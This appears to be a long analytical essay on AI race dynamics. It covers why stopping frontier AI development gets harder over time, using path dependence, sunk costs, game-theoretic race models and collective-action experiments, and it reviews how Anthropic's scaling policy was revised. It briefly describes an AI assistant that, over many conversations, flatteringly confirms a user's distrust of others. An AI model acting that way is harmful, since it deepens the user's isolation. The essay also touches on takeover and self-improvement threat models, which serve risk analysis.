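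In June, METR tested a newer model, Claude Mythos 5, on 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not establish an upper limit on what the model could do. METR still thought the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Later that month, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported that these capabilities were also getting harder to measure.

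If a reason to think a model is safe stops being true for later models, this does little harm as long as someone checks the reason before every step and knows what to do when it no longer holds. Developers can make harder tests when a model passes the existing ones easily, and passing them easily doesn't prove that the model is dangerous. But when test results are no longer clear, a developer will be tempted to rely on every earlier assessment having found the risk to be low. Those assessments may all have been correct, but most of them depended on a limitation that the next model might not have.

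## How going ahead makes it harder to stop later

A company may judge every risk correctly and still find it harder to stop each year, because its earlier decisions have increased what it would lose by stopping. Social scientists often use "path dependence" loosely, for any case in which history matters. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, prefers a stricter sense, in which each step makes another in the same direction more likely because there is more to lose by switching to an alternative. Economists call this process *increasing returns*.

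### Increasing returns

Pierson illustrates the process with a large urn that contains one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same color, and repeats this until the urn is full. After one red draw, the chance of drawing red again is 2/3. After ten red draws in a row, it is 11/12. The urn can end up almost entirely red, almost entirely black or anywhere in between, depending largely on the early draws. Adding five black balls at the start would raise the chance of drawing black from 1/2 to 6/7, but adding them to an urn of 1,000 balls would raise it by at most half a percentage point.

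W. Brian Arthur's *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) shows how sensible individual choices can produce the same pattern. In its model, buyers from two groups arrive in random order and choose between technologies A and B. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one group gets 2 more units of value from A, the other gets 2 more from B, and each purchase of a technology adds 0.1 units to its value for later buyers. If A happens to get more than 20 buyers ahead, even people who naturally prefer B will choose A, and A's lead will grow with every purchase.

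This can happen even if B would have become the better technology had people bought it. Arthur calls the result *lock-in*, a state in which the earlier choices are very costly or impossible to reverse. In the example, winning back a buyer who prefers B would take a subsidy of just over 0.5 when A is 25 buyers ahead, and more than 8 when A is 100 ahead. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, added that lock-in can become stronger when people try to predict what later buyers will choose. Investors in AI do something similar when they pay for power plants and data centers that will make money only if development continues.

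Pierson argues that politics is especially prone to increasing returns because formal institutions resist change, people in authority can use their position to gain more power, most political goals require many people to act together, and it is often unclear which policies have worked.

### When a path is a mistake

Liebowitz and Margolis, in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, accept that path dependence is common but doubt that it often leads to avoidable errors. They distinguish three degrees of it, using the victory of VHS over Betamax as the standard format for home video:

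- If the two formats were equally good, history decided which one won, but nobody was worse off. This is first-degree path dependence, which also covers a decision-maker who foresees all the later effects of a choice and accepts them.
- If Betamax turned out to be better in ways that nobody could have known at the time, people may regret the outcome, but they did not make a mistake. This is second-degree path dependence.
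- If people could have known that Betamax was better, and had a workable way to get it, the outcome was an avoidable error. This is third-degree path dependence.

Liebowitz and Margolis deny that Betamax was notably better. They complain that other economists present evidence for the two harmless kinds of path dependence as evidence of avoidable error. They also argue that such errors should be rare, because people who make small decisions may face all the consequences, and anyone losing out has a motive to find a better arrangement. If a better arrangement would cost more than it is worth, leaving things alone is not an error.

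The claim about AI requires third-degree path dependence, because it concerns a series of decisions that could have been avoided. If nobody could have known about the danger, a catastrophe would be second-degree, and better planning would not have prevented it. A deliberate gamble would be first-degree. The claim is therefore strongest where a company could have foreseen the problem, such as how much its debts would limit it later, and weakest where a capability surprises everyone.

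The reasons for optimism apply less well to AI catastrophe than to video recorders. Losses lead people to look for better arrangements only if the losses arrive while people can still change course. AI companies also bear only part of the harm they might cause. But Liebowitz and Margolis are right that people can plan for lock-in. A company that expects it can sign shorter contracts or borrow less.

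### Sunk costs and escalation

Money a company has already spent can change its next decision even if everyone reasons perfectly. Suppose a data center costs 100 to build and will earn 110 if the company uses it to train and sell a more powerful model. Before construction, going ahead offers a profit of 10, so an expected harm of more than 10 justifies stopping. Once the company has spent the 100, stopping means giving up 110. If a catastrophe would be a loss of 1,000, the risk that justifies stopping has risen from 1% to 11%.

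The company commits no fallacy at the second decision, because it cannot get the 100 back whatever it does. Its mistake, if it made one, was to build the data center on the assumption that it could decide about the risk later. A company that expected a risk of 5% should not have started building, but once the data center is built, it has good reason to continue. The effect is smaller if the building has other uses. If the company could earn 60 by running its existing models there, it would give up only 50 by stopping, and a risk above 5% would justify stopping.

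People may also put more into a failing course of action because they chose it, which psychologists call *escalation of commitment*. In *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy* (1976), Barry Staw had 240 business students play an executive allocating a company's research money. Some students chose which of two divisions would get the first $10 million, and others learned that a previous executive had chosen. All the students then saw several years of results and divided another $20 million between the two divisions. When the chosen division had done badly, students who had picked it themselves gave it about $13 million on average, while the other students gave it about $9 million.

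Both groups saw the same bad results, so the difference came from having made the earlier choice. However, the students were spending imaginary money. Personal responsibility also made little difference when the division had done well, so the experiment provides little evidence about a developer whose releases have all gone smoothly. It is more relevant after a serious incident, when the executives who approved a model must decide whether to withdraw it. An outsider or a new manager might judge that decision better.

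### What builds up around AI development

Companies build data centers and sign contracts for computing power before they know how much their future models will earn. In November 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, put the company's commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years and said he expected its annualized revenue to be just over $20 billion by the end of that year. OpenAI could pay for these commitments only if its revenue grew many times over, which would probably require much better models. If such a company considers delaying a model, it must ask whether it could still pay its suppliers, which may have borrowed money because they expected its payments. These contracts can be renegotiated, so the total overstates how committed the company is.

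High valuations have a similar effect even without debt. If investors buy shares at a price based on expectations of rapid growth, a long pause will cost them money even if the company stays profitable. Employees who hold shares will also lose money, including some who would have to recommend the pause.

Users also come to depend on particular models. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed an older model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT. So many users objected that the company restored it for paying customers within days, and did not retire it from ChatGPT until February 2026. Withdrawing a model that hospitals or banks had built into their daily work would be much harder.

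This kind of dependence can grow even before AI can do the work. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes "anticipatory disinvestment", in which people and firms stop investing in human skills they expect AI to replace. An employer that withdraws its AI system after one year can give the work back to the people who used to do it, but after ten years many of them will have left or retired, and nobody will have trained their successors.

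Revenue can also buy political influence. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the backers of Leading the Future, a political group that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to oppose strict AI regulation. On the other side, Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic both gained their influence by developing AI, and a company that had stopped years earlier would have had less to spend on either side.

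Governments acquire their own reasons to continue. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) describes a network of AI companies, investors, research organizations and defense agencies that the current American administration considers critical to military dominance. An official who wants to slow down a company that supplies the armed forces has to persuade colleagues who would not have cared a few years earlier.

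The use of AI in AI research may matter most, because it affects how much time people have to decide. In a passage that Lifland quotes, Amodei writes that AI companies have for years used models for jobs such as writing code to filter data and making calculations on their chips more efficient. The most extreme case would be models that build their own successors without human involvement or understanding. Each better model can shorten the time needed to make the next one, so a month's pause then means giving up more progress than before.

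Amodei proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. Lifland and colleagues estimate that if such a rule applied to every small improvement from January 2027, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. These are middle estimates with a wide range around them. Lifland's team recommends a longer wait.

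### Less time to react

Suppose it takes three months to decide on a mitigation and carry it out. In those three months, a dangerous capability grows 1.7-fold if it doubles every four months and 2.8-fold if it doubles every two. To finish before the capability reaches a dangerous level, the decision-maker must therefore begin when it is at about 59% of that level in the slower case and 35% in the faster one. In general, the decision-maker must begin at a fraction 2^(−T/D) of the dangerous level, where T is the time needed to decide and act and D is the doubling time.

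| Time needed to decide and act | Starting point if the capability doubles every four months | Starting point if it doubles every two months |
|---|---|---|
| Half a month | 92% | 84% |
| 3 months | 59% | 35% |
| 6 months | 35% | 12.5% |
| 12 months | 12.5% | 1.6% |

A rule that worked in the past can fail when growth speeds up. Suppose a company has always begun its three-month process when capabilities reached 59% of the dangerous level, which was just early enough while they doubled every four months. If its models now help with research and the doubling time falls to two months, then under the same rule capabilities will be 68% above the dangerous level when the process ends. Yet the rule's past success gives the company a reason to keep trusting it.

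Infrequent or inaccurate tests shorten the time further. A company that tests its models only every three months may discover a problem three months late, so a three-month process can effectively take up to six. If its tests also measure only two-thirds of a model's true ability, the company must start the process at a measured level that is a third lower still.

At 35% of the dangerous level, a model may not have caused any serious harm. Someone who asks for a delay then will have little evidence except a forecast, and refusing will look reasonable. If a company has already agreed what it will do and can act within half a month, it can instead wait until the capability reaches 84% of the dangerous level, even in the faster case.

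The calculation represents a capability as a single number that grows steadily and becomes dangerous at a known level. Real capabilities are harder to measure, and progress may stall. But uncertainty about the danger level is a reason to start earlier, since starting too late could be much worse than starting too early.

### A sudden end or a slow one

Writers on AI risk describe two ways in which the chance to stop could disappear. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls one of them *decisive*, meaning that an abrupt event, such as a superintelligence taking control, ends humanity or permanently cripples it. If a series of decisions leads to such an event, there is a last step after which people can no longer change the outcome.

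Kasirzadeh's alternative is an *accumulative* catastrophe, in which smaller harms build up slowly. Her example combines manipulation by AI assistants, security threats, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights. Any one of these might be manageable, but damage to one part of society can make other parts more fragile.

Kulveit and colleagues describe how humans could slowly lose influence even if AI systems never conspire or suddenly become more capable. Economies and governments now serve people fairly well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these institutions cannot function without human work. About 60% of American GDP goes to labor, and consumer spending, which people mostly fund by working, is about 70% of GDP.

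If AI did most of the work, people would lose their main source of income and the power to strike. A government that taxed AI profits instead of wages would have less reason to care what its citizens wanted. People might stay rich for a while even as their share of economic power shrank, so the usual statistics would look good. In the worst case, AI systems would eventually outbid people for land and energy until some people could no longer afford necessities.

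Each replacement of a person with an AI system would be justifiable on its own, for example because the system makes better decisions than a manager or costs less. Citizens would gradually lose the means of reversing the process, and there might be no single step at which stopping became impossible. This is path dependence in Pierson's strict sense. But the claim that going ahead makes it harder for decision-makers to stop later applies only while somebody, such as a government, still has the power to change course.

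Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, give a small-scale example of harm that builds up through acceptable steps. Someone repeatedly asks an AI assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each answer is sympathetic and plausible, but over many conversations the assistant confirms the same suspicion. They present this as an illustration, not as evidence that it happens. They think safety tests would tend to miss it because there is no dramatic event, the user's isolation may have other causes, and gradual changes in people are harder to measure than a single bad answer.

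In August 2026, Jedlička criticized both slow scenarios for describing only feedback that makes matters worse. They leave out conflict, political organization and other reactions that could slow the process, so in them society drifts toward disaster without meaningful opposition. Jedlička cites the historian Alex Roland, who compared a new technology to an open door that people can decide not to walk through. Predictions can also affect events. A rumor that a bank is failing can make it fail, and fear of powerful AI could set off major social conflict before the technology arrives.

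This is a good criticism of the scenarios as forecasts. It is less damaging to the argument that slow disempowerment is possible, because Jedlička shows that people would probably resist, but not that they would succeed. Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate, and answer that companies would use their growing wealth to influence governments and public opinion, making resistance harder. Much therefore depends on when people resist, since workers have much less power to strike effectively once they have been replaced.

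### When stopping becomes easier

Public concern can make mitigation politically easier. A politician who would have lost votes by slowing AI development in one year may win votes by doing so a few years later. Jedlička counts this kind of mobilization among the forces that could change AI's course. Better safety research also makes a pause easier to justify, because a pause accomplishes more when researchers know how to use the time.

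Even commercial success can make it easier to stop. A young company with nothing to sell may not survive a long delay, but a company that earns a great deal from its existing models can stop training new ones and still pay its staff. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes such a pause. The company stops research on more powerful models, and resumes training if its example does not lead others to pause. It moves people to alignment and product work instead of firing them, which is like finding another use for the building in the data center example. It also decides what the pause covers, so it can fit the pause to its existing teams.

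Nobody has measured whether these effects are larger than the growth in debts and dependence. Which is larger may also differ between decision-makers. For example, growing worry among voters might make it easier for a government to act in the same year that heavy debt makes it harder for a company.

### Whether a pause would be permanent

Some opponents of a pause argue that stopping would also cause lock-in. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026), a LessWrong essay, attributes AI progress to the long-run fall in the price of computing power and to growing investment in it. That investment growth depends on momentum and market sentiment. wolajacy expects that if a pause broke this momentum, it would be hard to restore, so a pause would probably lead to an "AI winter", a long period of little funding and slow progress. wolajacy considers never developing superintelligence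 worse than accepting even a moderate existential risk.

People sometimes abandon a technology for a long time. Airlines retired Concorde in 2003, and no supersonic airliner has replaced it. But Concorde had few customers, while hundreds of millions of people use AI. The essay's account also suggests that AI would be delayed for a long time rather than ended permanently, because computing would keep getting cheaper. If the price of computing halved every three years, a training run that costs $10 billion today would cost about $300 million in 15 years, and many more companies could pay for it.

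Katja Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks there is little risk that a halt would last extremely long. She argues that if AI is as valuable as its supporters believe, people will not forget about it. She compares those who worry about this to someone on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames for fear of never being warm again. She adds that she may be missing something, since so many people around her disagree.

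Grace has the better argument about permanence, because people can lift a pause after 20 years but cannot undo extinction. A 20-year delay would still be a great loss if AI could have cured diseases in that time. An international ban might also outlast its purpose, since the institutions that enforced it would resist change like any others. Governments could reduce that risk by deciding at the start what would end the pause.

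The fear of losing momentum also becomes a stronger reason to continue as companies go ahead. A pause would have interrupted very little when investors had put little money into AI, but it would disrupt more as they invest more. Someone who finds this argument against pausing convincing today will probably find it more convincing after the next round of spending.

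## The argument that others will go ahead anyway

A company that could afford to stop building an AI system may still see no point in stopping. If its rivals would build the same system a few months later, the danger would arrive almost as soon, and the company would have given up its revenue and its influence over how people use the technology. If it is also more careful than its rivals, stopping might make a catastrophe more likely. Every developer can reason this way at once, and each can be right about the effect of its own decision.

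### How little one developer adds

Suppose each AI developer has an independent 80% chance of building a system capable of killing everyone, and the first to succeed determines what happens to the world. That developer has a 90% chance of failing to align its system. With one developer, the risk of catastrophe is 72%. With two, the chance that at least one succeeds is 96%, so the risk is 86.4%. With three, the chance of success is 99.2% and the risk is 89.3%.

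The third developer adds only 2.9 percentage points to a risk that is already very high, so each of the three can truthfully say that quitting alone would lower the risk by only that much. But if all three quit together, the risk would fall by 89.3 points, far more than the 8.6 points their separate reductions add up to.

A careful developer has a better argument. If the third developer fails at alignment only half the time, and all three are equally likely to be first, the total risk is 76%, about ten points lower than if it had stayed out. Amodei makes a similar claim about Anthropic, whose founders thought they could lower the overall risk by starting the company. He admits that a leading company also accelerates the whole field, which the calculation leaves out. Developers can also misjudge their own chance of failure. If each of the three believes that it fails half the time and the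 other two fail 90% of the time, each will think that it is lowering the risk to 76%. If in fact they all fail 90% of the time, the risk is still 89.3%.

The argument is also much weaker when rivals are unlikely to succeed. If each developer had only a 10% chance of building the dangerous system, the risk would be 9% with one developer, 17% with two and 24% with three. The third would add seven percentage points, nearly as much as the first.

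### A model of the race

Competition can also change how careful each developer is. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and µ and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a team thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

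Suppose two teams with µ = 1 and e = 1 both start at full safety, and neither knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that gives up one percentage point of safety gains about 0.01 from its better chance of winning and loses about 0.005 from the added risk of disaster if it wins, so both teams make the cut. Further cuts are worthwhile until s falls to µ/(en), which here is 0.5. Each team is then as likely to win as it was at the start, but the winner now has a 50% chance of causing a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues calculate this end point directly, but say that in a long race teams could reach it through a "ratchet effect", as each reduces its precautions slightly in response to the others. Each reduction would seem acceptable when it was made, even though both teams would have rejected the final result.

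With five teams instead of two, the risk rises to 80%. Each team is less likely to win, so it has less to lose by making its own system dangerous.

More surprisingly, knowledge also raises the risk. If two teams know each other's capabilities, the risk is 67% instead of 50%. The stronger team always wins, but it has to cut safety to stay ahead when its rival is close behind. Halving the enmity lowers this risk to 42%, and eliminates the risk when the teams know nothing. In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought AI researchers were close to knowing nothing, because nobody knew how hard AI would be to build. Companies now publish test scores for each new model, so they know far more about one another.

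Adding teams to the race can lower the risk if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Under those conditions only weak teams gamble, and a weak team seldom wins against many others.

The model has a single race with one winner, and the teams cannot negotiate or submit to a regulator. It also assumes that safety always slows a team down. Parrack (2026) questions that assumption in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, pointing out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. If carelessness causes such delays, a more careful company may fall only slightly behind, or not at all.

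### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt

People often describe the AI race as a *prisoner's dilemma*, a game in which each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither defects than if both do. In a *stag hunt*, by contrast, two hunters can catch a stag only if they work together, but either can catch a hare alone. Each would rather hunt the stag if the other does too, and would otherwise rather hunt the hare. Cooperation can therefore last without a penalty for defecting, provided each hunter trusts the other to keep hunting the stag.

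Which game describes AI depends largely on how bad a catastrophe would be compared with losing the race. Suppose two states can each race toward superintelligence or hold back. If only one races, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe that harms both, and otherwise it wins. If both race, they take less care, so the chance of catastrophe rises to 25%, and otherwise each is equally likely to win. Winning is worth 1, losing to the rival is worth −1, and if both hold back, each gets 0.

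| Loss from a catastrophe | Racing alone | Holding back while the rival races | Both racing | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.40 | −1.30 | −0.75 | Race, whatever the rival does (prisoner's dilemma) |
| 7 | −0.20 | −1.90 | −1.75 | Do the same as the rival (stag hunt) |
| 10 | −0.65 | −2.35 | −2.50 | Hold back, whatever the rival does |

The game becomes a stag hunt when the loss exceeds about 5.7, and above 8.5 neither state should race at all. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2025), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue that the danger of a race to superintelligence makes it a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues find that any of these situations is possible, and add another in which the leading state pauses but the weaker one races because it sees a chance to overtake. In their model, racing is most tempting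 when the two states are nearly level. They think the conditions for a stable pause are limited now but improving as more people come to fear losing control of AI.

In the stag hunt, a state's best choice depends on what it expects its rival to do. If a catastrophe counts as −7, the state should hold back when it thinks the rival is more than 43% likely to do so too. If it considers losing to the rival just as bad as a catastrophe, so that both count as −7, the game is still a stag hunt, but the state has to be 94% sure that the rival will hold back before doing so itself. A government can therefore convince itself to race by exaggerating what a rival would do after winning. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but objects that Amodei's case for the grave danger of a Chinese lead is "more asserted than demonstrated".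 For example, it is unclear how a slightly better model would lead to military domination.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

Even players who all fear the same disaster may fail to prevent it if they don't know how much restraint is enough. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested this in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* with 400 German students in groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1, and every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost either €15 or an unknown amount between €10 and €20, depending on the group. Some groups knew that the threshold was 150 chips, while others knew only that it was equally likely to be anywhere from 100 to 200. Before buying, the students proposed a group target and pledged their own contributions, but neither was binding.

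| What was uncertain | Average chips bought per group | Groups that avoided disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 150.9 | 8 of 10 |
| The size of the loss | 155.5 | 10 of 10 |
| The threshold | 77.2 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 79.9 | 0 of 10 |

Cooperation collapsed when the threshold was uncertain, but uncertainty about the size of the disaster did not harm it. Groups that didn't know the threshold proposed higher targets than the others but then bought about half as many chips. When only the threshold was uncertain, 82% of the students bought fewer chips than they had pledged, compared with 2% when it was known.

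The prices explain why. When the threshold is known to be 150, the game is a stag hunt, because if the other nine students have bought 135 chips, the tenth can spend €6 on the last 15 and avoid losing €15. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Each chip after the hundredth lowers the chance of losing €15 by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each student, and the chip also pays each student €0.05. An expensive chip therefore costs its buyer €1 and returns €0.20, although it is worth €2 to the group.

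Those students made all their purchases at once, whereas AI developers decide repeatedly. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had groups of six contribute money over ten rounds. When the threshold was $120, 90% of groups reached it. When it could be anything from $0 to $240, only 30% reached $120. Groups gave similar amounts in the first five rounds whether or not they knew the threshold, but those that didn't know it gave significantly less in the last five. Some groups learned before round 6 that the threshold was between $108 and $132, and 70% of these reached $120. That improvement could have been due to chance, since there were only ten groups of each kind. Narrowing the range only to between $84 and $156 made hardly any difference.

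The uncertainty may have to be very small before people cooperate. Barrett and Dannenberg repeated their experiment with narrower ranges for the threshold in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. No group avoided disaster when the threshold could be anywhere between 140 and 160 chips, but four in ten did when the range was 145 to 155.

Nobody knows precisely at what point further AI development would become disastrous. At each step, a developer that holds back lowers the risk for everyone by an uncertain amount, but it alone bears the losses from holding back. If it knew the threshold, it could identify the last safe step and see that going further would be disastrous. Without that knowledge, it has the same weak incentive to hold back at every step, and even less reason to do so when it sees others going ahead.

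Cooperation may be harder in AI than in these experiments, where nobody could win a prize by crossing the threshold first. But the students also risked very little. If each had stood to lose €100 instead of €15, an expensive chip would have been worth €1.05 to its buyer, and buying it would have made sense even with an uncertain threshold. Developers who believed they were risking their own lives might cooperate more than the students did.

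### Companies, states and the American lead

AI companies can point to rivals at home and abroad, and some of their safety frameworks allow them to weaken their safeguards if a competitor has already released a similar system without safeguards. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) collect examples in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has stressed the importance of actions that "accelerate American innovation and slow geopolitical rivals", and President Trump has declared, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In 2024, a congressional commission recommended building artificial general intelligence through a program modeled on the Manhattan Project. Anthropic has asked for a slowdown, but it also wrote in a 2026 policy paper that democracies must lead in AI.

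In an interview with ChinaTalk in early 2025, Amodei explained how he reconciles these positions. One law can make all American companies slow down together, but no such law binds the United States and China. He called the objection that China would jump ahead if America slowed down "absolutely correct". He favored restricting exports of advanced chips, which would widen the American lead and leave time for safety. With a two-year lead, the United States could perhaps spend six months making its own systems safe, but it would have no good options if the countries were level.

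On this view, a democracy can slow down only as far as its lead allows. If it can use a quarter of its lead, as in Amodei's example, a country six months ahead could slow down by only six weeks. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a similar argument in 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, writing that the United States could "cash in" part of a healthy lead to get safety right. But a country that speeds up to build a lead also reaches the dangerous systems sooner, and it can keep putting off using that lead. Rendall and colleagues add that the plan depends on China not attacking first and on an American government that wants to use its lead for safety. They see little sign that the Trump administration does.

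A slowdown may also reduce the American lead less than one would expect. The AI Futures Project argues that slowing American companies would slow China too, because the American models that Chinese companies could steal, or whose outputs they could use to train their own models, would be weaker. If half of China's progress depended on American progress, a six-month American pause would reduce the lead by about three months. Parrack thinks that a lead of a few months is an illusion if China can take most of it overnight in these ways, and that slowing down would give American companies time to improve their security.

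Parrack considers computing power a more important advantage, and estimates that the United States has about nine times as much of it for AI as China. A leading American company with 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese competitor might do research 1.9 times as fast, so it could use some of its capacity for safety and still keep up. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* similarly estimates that specific safety demands would set the United States back perhaps 1–2% in the race. That figure does not cover a long pause by one country alone. The advantage in computing power also depends partly on export controls, which the United States has repeatedly loosened, for example by allowing Nvidia to sell its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. Loosening them is hard to reconcile with the view that the country cannot spare a few months for safety,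 though it doesn't prove that American officials are insincere about the race.

### Whether rivals would really go ahead

The argument that others will go ahead anyway depends on a prediction that decision-makers seldom check. Anthony Aguirre notes in *Keep the Future Human* (2023) that Americans can make this argument about China, the Chinese about America, and Europeans about both. Rendall and colleagues find that China does not yet appear determined to reach superintelligence first, at least in public. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Much of the lobbying behind this story comes from technology companies, which benefit if the government believes it.

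Some evidence points the other way. According to Roussel and colleagues, the American Enterprise Institute responded to a 2025 call for a ban on superintelligence by pointing to Alibaba, whose chief executive had announced a plan to reach superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. Amodei told ChinaTalk that, as he understood it, Chinese officials had shown little interest when an American delegation raised AI safety. A company's announcement and a lack of enthusiasm in one set of talks are both weak evidence about a government's intentions. But a secret Chinese program would also be consistent with the public record.

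A false prediction can become true if people act on it. In the stag hunt above, suppose each state is 60% confident that the other will hold back, which is more than the 43% it needs to hold back itself. Both then hold back. If talk of a race lowers one state's confidence to 40%, it starts racing, and its rival then has good reason to race too. Each can now cite the other's behavior as proof that restraint would have been pointless. Rendall and colleagues fear that American talk of a race could push China into one this way.

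A decision-maker can test the prediction by proposing mutual restraint. When Amodei called for a slowdown in September 2026, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX, which owns xAI, responded favorably, as Karpf notes. Welcoming a proposal is easy, and the two men may have expected nothing to come of it. Still, their response is evidence against the assumption that rivals would reject any slowdown, and a company would not have had that evidence without asking. Testing China's intentions is harder, because an agreement would need some way to detect cheating. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei supports seeking such cooperation while keeping export controls in place, and praises the White House for taking steps toward a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

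## Safety promises and their revision, 2023 to 2026

Others had proposed mutual restraint before Amodei called for a slowdown in 2026. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter calling on all AI developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. A month earlier, OpenAI had written that "at some point" it might be important for leading developers to agree to limit the growth of the computing power they used. The signatories agreed and wrote that "that point is now."

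Prominent researchers signed the letter, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, but Elon Musk was the only leader of an AI company who did, according to *What open letters have been written about AI safety?* Sam Altman said that April that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5. Amodei later gave as his reason that nobody knew how to use the extra time. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months after the letter.

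OpenAI's "at some point" had no date or test, so the company could always say that the point had not yet come. Developers then began to publish safety frameworks with more specific promises. In the main decisions since the letter, companies kept some promises and weakened others.

| Date | Decision-maker | Decision | Effect on mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Leading AI developers | Did not join the six-month pause | Declined |
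| September 2023 | Anthropic | Promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind | New promise |
| September 2024 | California's governor | Vetoed SB 1047 | Declined |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Allowed itself to adjust safeguards if a rival lacked them | Weakened promise |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Activated stricter safeguards | Kept promise |
| July 2025 | OpenAI | Activated stricter safeguards | Kept promise |
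| September 2025 | California | Enacted SB 53 | Acted |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Dropped its promise to pause alone | Weakened promise |
| July 2026 | European Union | Postponed duties for high-risk AI | Delayed |

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic (2023) published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modeled loosely on the safety levels of biology laboratories. Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release if its models became too capable for its safeguards. It would test models every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective computing power, with a safety margin so that the tests gave early warning. It also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

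Under the policy, Anthropic could not justify a model's risks by arguing that rivals' models were just as dangerous. It would measure those risks against a baseline that excluded other companies' language models, because the fact that those models pose a catastrophic risk "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to." The only exception was an extreme emergency in which AI would help avert the danger, such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent.

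Anthropic kept an important part of this promise in May 2025, when it activated its ASL-3 safeguards with the release of Claude Opus 4. These included filters to block help with chemical and biological weapons. The company had not shown that the model was dangerous enough to require them, but it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low. Holden Karnofsky, who later led the policy's rewrite, believes Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to misuse without a policy like this one. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026), he explains that the work needed help from many teams with other priorities, and that having a public goal got them to cooperate.

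Anthropic loosened other parts of the policy as they came into use. In October 2024, it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late, and it extended the interval between rounds from three months to six. In March 2025, about two months before it activated ASL-3, it dropped its promise to define the tests for each safety level before reaching the level below. On May 14, 2025, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, and activated it eight days later.

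Anthropic justified the revisions by saying that frequent testing had left its teams too little time to improve their methods, that dangerous capabilities did not come in neat levels, and that the weapons risk came mainly from large numbers of users, not from employees stealing a model. Revisions made just before a requirement applies look suspicious, but companies also study requirements most closely then, so honest corrections would tend to come at the same time.

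The exception for rivals changed the most, as Williams and Freund (2026), in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, describe.

| Version | When rivals' behavior could justify going ahead |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | Only in an extreme emergency |
| October 2024 | If another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards |
| February 2026 | No exception needed, because Anthropic promises to delay only in limited cases, such as when it has a clear lead |

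### Why Anthropic dropped the promise

Anthropic (2026) gave three main reasons for the February 2026 version. Its tests had proved too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade other companies or governments to act. American politics had shifted toward competitiveness and growth. And some safeguards for more capable models might be impossible for one company to achieve. The research organization RAND had described the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

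Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) also argues that if careful developers paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic had rejected this argument about rivals in 2023. It acknowledges that the situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

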